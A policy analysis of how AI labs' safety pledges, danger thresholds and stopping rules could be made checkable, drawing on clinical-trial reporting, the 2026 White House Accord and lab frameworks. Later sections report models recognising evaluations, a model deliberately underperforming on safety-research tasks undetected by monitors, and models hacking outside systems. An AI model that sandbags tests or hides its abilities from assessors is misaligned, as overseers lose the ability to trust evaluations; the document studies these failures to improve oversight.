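The duty to post results is even easier to check, because the register shows both the deadline and whether results have been posted. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole register and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (41 percent) and for 2,686 (64 percent) in all. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018.

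Companies did better than universities and hospitals, with about three times the odds of reporting on time. Sponsors with the most registered trials had nearly twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. US government bodies had the worst record of any type of sponsor, reporting 31 percent of their trials on time.

This pattern suggests that many sponsors are disorganised and relatively few are hiding failures. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, say the same from their own experience, and blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibility. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, is harsher, saying that companies far too often suppress unfavourable results. Either way, the results are missing when a doctor looks for evidence about a drug.

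Newer figures are not much better. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 percent of the trials that very probably fall under the rule. This may be a modest improvement on the 36 percent missing in 2019, but the two analyses selected trials differently, and the law firm King & Spalding noted that the agency did not disclose the period it examined. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that, on average, the studies' results also appeared after the one-year limit.

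The law allows fines of $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, or about $5.4 million for results a year late. But the FDA has hardly used its powers. It sent 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026, and eight formal ones between 2021 and April 2026. In July, the list of formal notices in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* still showed no fines. When campaigners petitioned for tougher action, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices but declined to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

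In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The chance of detection here is close to 100 percent because anyone with a web browser can find a breach. But the penalty is close to zero, so even a tiny gain from ignoring the rule, such as saving a few days of staff time, can outweigh the penalty. DeVito and colleagues also suggest that the lack of enforcement may explain the poor compliance.

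### How far the comparison with AI training holds

Drug sponsors accept most of this supervision because they need permission to proceed. A company cannot ship its drug to hospitals without the FDA's exemption, enrol patients without an ethics board's approval, or sell the drug without the FDA's approval. Posting results comes after the trial and is usually not a condition of anything further, which may be why so many sponsors neglect it. An AI lab under a voluntary protocol has no equivalent approval to seek. The other signatories will probably get better compliance if they make filing plans and results a condition of each next stage of work than if they set a deadline after the run.

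A more basic objection is that a training run has no single question to answer. The lab adjusts the data and methods as it goes, so a rigid plan would soon be out of date. But preregistration allows declared changes, so a lab could amend its plan during a run and leave a dated record of each amendment.

Medicine also has exploratory trials. In a phase 1 trial, researchers give a new drug to a small number of people to find a tolerable dose. One common design starts with three patients at a low dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients try the same dose, and if two or more do, the researchers stop raising it. The researchers decide how they will respond to severe reactions before they know which dose is too high. A lab could likewise choose its tests and its response to each result in advance, without predicting the scores.

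*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that phase 1 drug trials are among the many studies that the law does not require to be registered or to post results. They still need the FDA's exemption and an ethics board's approval. The United States therefore relies on private review for its most exploratory human research and does not require public disclosure. Competitors who wanted to check one another would get little from that arrangement unless they trusted the reviewer.

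Secrecy is an obstacle because a lab's training plan would show rivals which data and methods it considers promising. Drug companies have trade secrets too, and the rules allow for them. ClinicalTrials.gov does not reveal whether a trial belongs to an application to market a drug, and DeVito and colleagues had to leave out 666 trials whose sponsors had obtained permission to report late. But disclosing a trial's primary outcome reveals much less than disclosing how a model is trained. An AI register could similarly require only a few facts, such as which safety tests the lab will run, when it will run them, and what it will do at each result.

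The lab could keep the rest of the plan confidential and publish only a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text. In practice, nobody can produce a different document with the same hash. If the lab later showed the plan to an assessor, the assessor could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the text. The lab could still cheat by publishing hashes of several plans and later revealing the most convenient one, so the register would have to accept only one plan for each run and record every amendment in order.

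Publishing a plan, or a hash of it, would not show that the lab had followed the plan. In a drug trial, much of the evidence lies outside the sponsor's control. Hospitals keep the patients' records, and inspectors can compare them with the sponsor's figures. A large trial is also hard to hide, since it involves thousands of patients and many doctors. In a training run, one company normally holds the plan, the model and all the test results. An outsider could compare the company's final report with its registered plan, as the COMPare team did with clinical trials, and catch a missing test or a changed threshold. But the outsider would need evidence not produced by the lab to detect invented results or an unregistered run.

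## The White House Accord of 2026 and earlier joint pledges

A regulator can stop a drug trial that departs from its approved plan, but nobody has comparable power over an AI lab that ignores its joint safety pledges. Labs have made these pledges in short public texts, usually at a government's invitation. The main texts are the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

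### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more had joined by the following summer. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, report publicly on what the models could do, and invest in security to protect unreleased weights. The commitments had no deadlines, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

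In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On weight security, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so their scores measure how much an outsider could confirm, which for weight security was very little. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. The team concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

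The Seoul text at least included a deadline. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how they would handle severe risks, before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. METR counted twelve published frameworks that March, when 20 companies had signed, and anyone can repeat that count. The signatories also made a more serious promise, not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below a set limit. To check that, an outsider would need to know the limit and see the test results, but the company sets the limit and holds the results.

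### What the six companies signed

The Accord is one page long, with a second page for signatures. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese lab.

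Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to put in place four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
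2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They accepted that turning the steps into law "over time" may make sense. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

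### The four layers and the six questions

The table applies the first five of the six questions to each layer.

| Layer | Claim | Measure | Who holds the evidence | Who else sees it | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | "Robust" monitoring, and no unintended access to systems | No tests, scores or list of models | The company | Auditor and board committee | The owner of a hacked system may notice, but weak monitoring could stay hidden |
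| Internal team | Controls work and the company fixes problems | No deadline for fixes, no minimum staff or powers | The company | Auditor and board committee | An employee speaks out |
| External auditor | An independent assessment takes place | No audit standard, frequency or minimum access | Auditor and company | Board committee | A missing auditor may be noticeable, a shallow audit much less so |
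| Board committee | Independent directors oversee the rest | No schedule of meetings, no test of independence | The board | Nobody outside the company | A director resigns or a shareholder sues |

No row lists a consequence for a breach, the subject of the sixth question. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of repercussions in the pact, and added that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

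A less obvious weakness is the phrase "operating as intended", which sets the standard for both the internal team and the auditor. Suppose a lab designs a monitor to read 1 percent of what a model does during training. If the monitor does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the control operates as intended, even if 1 percent is far too little. The Army's test for live anthrax at Dugway had the same flaw. Staff carried it out as planned, but the planned sample was too small. An auditor would need a common standard to judge whether the controls are good enough.

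The layers resemble those used to check company accounts. US law requires a listed company to have an independent audit committee and an outside auditor. It also requires much that the Accord leaves out. The auditor must judge the accounts against common accounting rules, the company must publish the auditor's opinion, and since 2002 a separate oversight board has inspected the auditors.

The Accord also sets no test for which models count as "frontier", so a lab could decide that a particular model falls outside it. None of its four layers covers reporting training compute or securing model weights, though the 2023 commitments did mention weight security.

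Existing law might still provide a sanction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive customers, including by breaking public promises. But it would have to show that the promise was false, which is difficult when the promise is only to have "robust" controls. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date would be much easier to enforce. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC.

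### Dates for the auditors

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the FTC's chairman is one of three vice chairs. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton also co-leads a working group on the Accord. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate corrective action, but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

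The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

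These dates make the Accord easier to check, but they help more with some commitments than others. On 1 January anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap. Outsiders can confirm that it has hired an auditor only if somebody names the auditor. A company that only aims to hold a board meeting has not broken its word if the meeting does not happen. The Accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

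The auditor's task has also become less clear. Under the September text, the auditor assesses the company's controls. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model requires continuing access to it, whereas procedures can be reviewed through documents and interviews. The statement also leaves open whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own. If each writes its own, a company could learn that a rival had met the rival's standards without learning whether they were strict.

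### Whether labs should police themselves

Supporters of voluntary rules argue that such rules are quicker to adopt than laws and easier to revise. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier congressional report obsolete, and that consensus in Congress was elusive. Trump argued that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. Both points have some merit. The federal government took more than fourteen months to replace its policy on dangerous biological research, while the companies agreed on their first deadlines nine weeks after signing the Accord. But the Accord was quick partly because it postponed the hardest decisions, such as what counts as an adequate control.

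Trump also believes that self-interest will make the companies act responsibly. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This gives companies a reason to avoid accidents that would ruin their reputation, but it is less reassuring about a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage it does to others. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks, since the public bears the harm from unsafe decisions.

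A *New York Times* report published on the day of the signing gave the critics some support. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the newspaper reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an internal team can warn executives and still be overruled. The public learned of the warnings through company emails seen by the newspaper, and under the Accord the auditor's findings could remain just as private.

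Another argument for joint rules is that they protect a cautious lab from its competitors. If a safety test adds six weeks to a training run, a lab that adopts it alone falls six weeks behind, which wouldn't happen if every lab adopted it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July described this problem when they wrote that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

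The Accord does little to solve this problem. It doesn't address the pace of development, and it gives Anthropic no way to learn what xAI's auditor has found. A cautious lab is protected only if it can see that its rivals are also complying. Amodei, who has his own plan for pacing development, signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg also described it as a start.

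OpenAI's paper on safety cases, published the same month, goes further on one point by proposing that a lab produce a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe) before continuing a reinforcement learning run. If the labs adopted this as a common rule, outsiders could confirm that a lab had filed its safety case on time, although they would need expertise and access to judge whether the argument was sound. Drug companies are more careful about conditions they must meet before work can continue than about deadlines after a trial. In November OpenAI's leaders also proposed that labs agree on limits to AI capabilities.

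### Agreements between competitors

An agreement to slow down could break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If rival labs agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for a better product, and a court might see this as a limit on output. Customers who proved they lost money could claim three times their losses.

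Safety is a weaker defence for restricting competition than it may seem. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the Court held that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

Two antitrust cases against car makers are closer to an AI slowdown because they concern technical progress. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do better. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the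 arrangement. Labs that agreed to delay a dangerous model would have a much better motive than the car makers, but they too would be competitors holding back a technology together.

The European case also shows what competitors may safely do together. The Commission told the car makers that it had no objection to a common design for the filler neck of the tank that holds the exhaust-cleaning fluid, or to discussing quality standards for the fluid. By the same reasoning, labs are safer when they agree on how to test and report than when they agree on what to build or when. This is a rough ordering for the United States:

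| Agreement between labs | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Congress for binding rules | Very low | Courts protect joint petitions to government |
| Use common tests and reporting formats | Low | Each lab still decides what to build and when |
| Share technical details of security flaws and incidents | Low | Labs can leave out prices and product plans |
| Pause when a model fails an agreed safety test | Uncertain | The agreement limits output, but only in response to a specific danger |
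| Delay all new models for a fixed period | High | The agreement resembles a plain limit on output |

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) examines the fourth kind of agreement in detail. Under its scheme, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work and notifies the others, which pause related work. The paper describes versions in which developers agree among themselves to pause, all use a single auditor, or are required by law to pause. It singles out competition law as an obstacle. A legal requirement largely avoids this obstacle, because developers would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

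The president's signature on the Accord gives the companies little protection from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and ruled that tacit approval by officials would not have given them immunity. The FTC enforces competition law, so its chairman's role in the task force may make federal action against the signatories less likely. But customers and state attorneys general can also sue, and labs that sell in Europe must satisfy the European Commission.

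Labs can reduce their antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, though a favourable answer does not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let competing medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Participants must keep records of their meetings that the Justice Department and the FTC can inspect. If AI labs took part, these records would also give the government evidence of what the labs had agreed and whether they were carrying it out.

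## The labs' own danger thresholds and stopping rules

The companies that signed the Accord have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls. Several can build on their published safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and describe what the lab will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development.

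A lab's safety framework serves some of the same purposes as a trial protocol, but the lab writes the rules, decides whether it has met them, and can change them.

### Three frameworks compared

The table covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the 2025 version that METR compared.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
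|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| What counts as crossing | The company judges that a written description applies | The company judges that a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability | The company judges that a model has reached a "Critical Capability Level" |
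| When the lab assesses models | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models | Before deployment, and sometimes during development | Regularly, with tests meant to give early warning |
| What must follow | Security, monitoring and testing projects; delay only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | A response plan, and a safety case before general release |
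| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can change the text | The board, after consulting a trust | Company leadership, advised by the same group | The company |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define their danger thresholds qualitatively. For biological weapons, Anthropic's lower threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's High threshold is the ability to give novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether a model would help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Two honest assessors could study the same model and disagree about whether it meets any one of these thresholds.

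OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, describes automated tests with numerical performance levels that the company sets in advance. A model that reaches one of these levels may have crossed a threshold, so OpenAI gathers further evidence, for example from human experts who try to draw out the dangerous ability. The final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so an outsider who saw a score above one of these levels still couldn't say that OpenAI had to act on it.

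Judgment can also make a lab more careful. OpenAI treats a single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule this out. A rigid rule might have classified those models as below the threshold. But outsiders see the cautious decisions only when the company chooses to describe them, and they have no way to count the less cautious ones.

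At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors, so the trust is more independent than an ordinary management committee, though it is still part of Anthropic's own governance.

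### How Anthropic moved away from fixed levels

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was much closer to a checkable rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards required at each, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The policy also set numbers for testing, including a three-month interval, 1 percent of computing power for elicitation, and a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and dangerous ones.

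A year later, the company reviewed its own compliance and found several lapses, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, which is probably right, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The October 2024 version extended the interval to six months and replaced the figures for elicitation and the buffer with general requirements. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

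Anthropic had reasonable grounds for this. Teams rushing to meet a deadline did worse tests, and the most accurate tests changed faster than the board could approve them. But the old rules were specific enough for the company to find and report its lapses, such as missing a deadline by three days. The new rules call for arguments with no due date, so a similar delay would no longer count as a lapse.

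Anthropic has also changed a requirement shortly before it took effect. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic explained that the dangers ASL-3 addresses did not depend much on a few skilled employees stealing a model. Outsiders could see the change because the company publishes each version of its policy with a log of changes. A shared protocol would need at least the same disclosure, and preferably a rule that changes made after a run begins do not apply to that run.

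The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now warns that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the old pledge was never as firm as it looked, because Anthropic could always revise it and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitment.

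Anthropic still uses the term AI Safety Levels for the safeguards it has now. For future models, it has replaced the list of required controls with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make. What remains of the pause is a pair of conditional promises:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
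- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed until it matches their level of risk reduction.

Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and the company concedes that it often will not know enough. A lab could go years without pausing and break neither promise, because the evidence never became clear. A shared protocol could help by requiring every lab to show the others what safeguards it used, which would give Anthropic evidence for judging whether its second promise applies.

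### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

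This may not make voluntary frameworks binding, because labs can put their legal commitments in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet the Californian and European requirements, but said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. Anthropic also handles its statutory duties in separate compliance documents. A lab could therefore break a promise in its better-known framework without necessarily breaking the law.

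OpenAI's legal document also has a gap where a training protocol would need the most detail. Its processes apply to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. A law that punishes a company for departing from its own framework also gives the company a reason to promise less. Common minimum terms, written by someone other than the lab, would reduce that incentive.

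### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example of these problems. The worry is that models that can do AI research will help build better models, which will do research faster still, and that other dangers will then arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Under the current policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, with automated research plausibly a major reason.

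Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which normal progress is a ninefold gain a year, made up of three times the computing power and three times the efficiency. Two such years give 9 × 9, an 81-fold gain, so that is what one year must deliver to meet the threshold. In general,

speed-up = log(actual yearly gain) / log(normal yearly gain)

If the actual gain is 60-fold, the speed-up is 1.86 assuming a normal gain of 9, which is below the threshold, but 2.10 assuming a normal gain of 7, which is above it. The result therefore depends on how fast the lab would have progressed without much help from AI, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic compares the current rate both with its estimate of that baseline and with the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. The comparison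 with past progress is easier to check, but only for someone who has the company's data.

The threshold's wording has also changed. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that an earlier version had been met required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It clarified in April that the doubling referred to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text as the latest version on 2 December.

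*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering. In October the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, in the safety documentation for its new model Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

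Both statements can be true, as Zinner notes, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. Allowing for expectations also makes sense, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is finished, and a safety rule triggered only by the benchmark would take effect too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold.

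Outsiders can hardly check the announcement because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The claim has some legal weight because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, but the securities regulator does not vouch for the document's accuracy.

A lab that keeps quiet is more worrying. Anthropic's announcement imposed duties on the company, so there is little reason to suspect it of exaggerating its caution. A less scrupulous lab with the same data could say that it expected only a 1.8-fold speed-up, and to prove a breach, someone would have to show what its leaders privately believed. A shared rule could reduce this problem by making each lab file a numerical forecast every quarter, under seal if necessary. Outsiders could then compare the forecasts with what happened and notice if a lab's were always a little too low.

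Some of what Anthropic must do next is easier to check. Its policy requires a risk report every three to six months, so the one after August's is due by February 2027. The plan for this threshold also includes review by at least one outside expert, logs of all critical development work, and ambitious security research. It is less clear whether the promises to delay now apply. They depend on a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the threshold, and it has not said that any model does.

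The three labs define the point of danger differently. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A lab progressing at twice its normal speed could meet Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's. Competitors need a single definition to check whether everyone is following the same rule.

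### What a checkable threshold has to fix

A test of research ability is easier to define precisely than a rate of progress. For example, the labs could agree on a set of 100 AI research tasks and require a lab to halt reinforcement learning if its model completes 20 or more of them. The agreement would have to settle several other details, because a lab could exploit any left open.

| Detail | Example of a fixed term | What a lab could do without it |
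|---|---|---|
| Task set and version | Version 2.1, which an outside assessor keeps secret | Switch to an easier version, or train on the tasks |
| Elicitation | Ten attempts per task, with specified tools and a fixed computing budget | Give the model one attempt and no tools |
| Scoring | An automatic check decides whether each task succeeded | Reject successes as incomplete |
| Decision rule | One run of the test; 20 successes means stop | Run it repeatedly, or call the result inconclusive |
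| Date | Before reinforcement learning begins, then every 14 days | Test early, while the model is still weak |

The way a test elicits a model's abilities can affect the result more than the choice of model does. If a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a given task on each attempt, it will complete about 5 of 100 tasks with one attempt at each. If it gets ten independent attempts at each task and needs only one success, it will complete about 40 (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The number of attempts the test instructions allow can therefore put the same model well below or well above a threshold set between those two scores.

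Luck matters too. Imagine a model whose true success rate under the agreed conditions is 25 percent, so that it ought to trigger the halt. On average it completes 25 of the 100 tasks, but the number varies from run to run. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes fewer than 20 is

P(X ≤ 19) ≈ 0.10, where X follows a binomial distribution with *n* = 100 and *p* = 0.25

So about one time in ten, the lab may carry on. Suppose it secretly runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score. The chance that at least one of three independent runs falls below 20 is 1 − 0.90³, or about 27 percent. Every reported answer is genuine, and nothing in the published result would look wrong. Drug companies that switched outcomes had a similar freedom, and a similar remedy is for the lab to register the number of runs beforehand and report them all. Having an independent assessor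 run the test would give stronger protection, because a lab can leave an inconvenient run out of its records.

Changing the limit or the size of the test also changes the odds. The table compares the dangerous model with a safer one whose true rate is 15 percent.

| Rule | Chance that the 25 percent model may continue | Chance that the 15 percent model must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, stop at 20 | 10 percent | 11 percent |
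| The same, but the lab reports the lowest of three runs | 27 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 100 tasks, stop at 14 | Under 1 percent | 65 percent |
| 400 tasks, stop at 80 | Under 1 percent | Under 1 percent |

Lowering the limit to 14 catches nearly all dangerous models, but it also stops a safer model about two-thirds of the time, which labs would probably not tolerate for long. A longer test misses fewer dangerous models and stops safer ones less often. But good research tasks are expensive to write, and an assessor would learn less from 400 similar tasks than from 400 independent ones.

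The labs still have to decide whether 20 is the right limit. That depends on which abilities they judge to be dangerous, and their judgment will look much like the thresholds they now state in words. But they can argue about it once, before the run, when none of them knows what score its new model will get.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculations assume that the model is trying, but a language model may work out that it is being tested and behave differently. In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists among the limitations of its analysis that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed,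 and that they might have stronger hidden abilities.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, reported that the GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of graded items when staff described coding work as safety research, and about 16 percent when they described matched work as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. The tasks were not danger tests, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Still, a gap of that size would be enough to move many models across a threshold.

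If the model with a true rate of 25 percent deliberately fails a quarter of the tasks it could complete on the 100-task test, its apparent rate drops to about 19 percent, and its chance of passing rises from 10 to 59 percent. Adding tasks no longer helps. With 400 tasks and a limit of 80, the model passes about 72 percent of the time, because the larger sample measures the apparent rate more precisely.

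Assessors can look for signs of this, for instance by checking whether a model fails easy tasks but completes harder ones of the same kind, or by training it briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. Both require more access than sending questions to the model. A protocol should at least stop treating a low score as proof that a model is safe. Anthropic now asks that its external reviewers understand how evaluations can mislead. It also recommends that the industry adopt very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a safety judgment.

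### The decision to start or continue a run

Because tests can miss a danger, some labs want developers to write safety cases, which engineers have long used for dangerous systems such as nuclear plants and aircraft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, as well as to deploy. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for very powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

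OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for a safety case before a reinforcement learning run continues, which is a difficult time to write one. The evidence available then comes from earlier models and the current model as it stands, but the danger comes from what the model will become. An argument that the model is unable to cause harm may hold on the first day of the run and fail in the third week. The safety case therefore has to list the conditions that would invalidate it, such as a test score above some limit or an escape from the test environment. OpenAI already records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. If it published those conditions before a run and promised to halt when one occurred, they would serve as a stopping rule.

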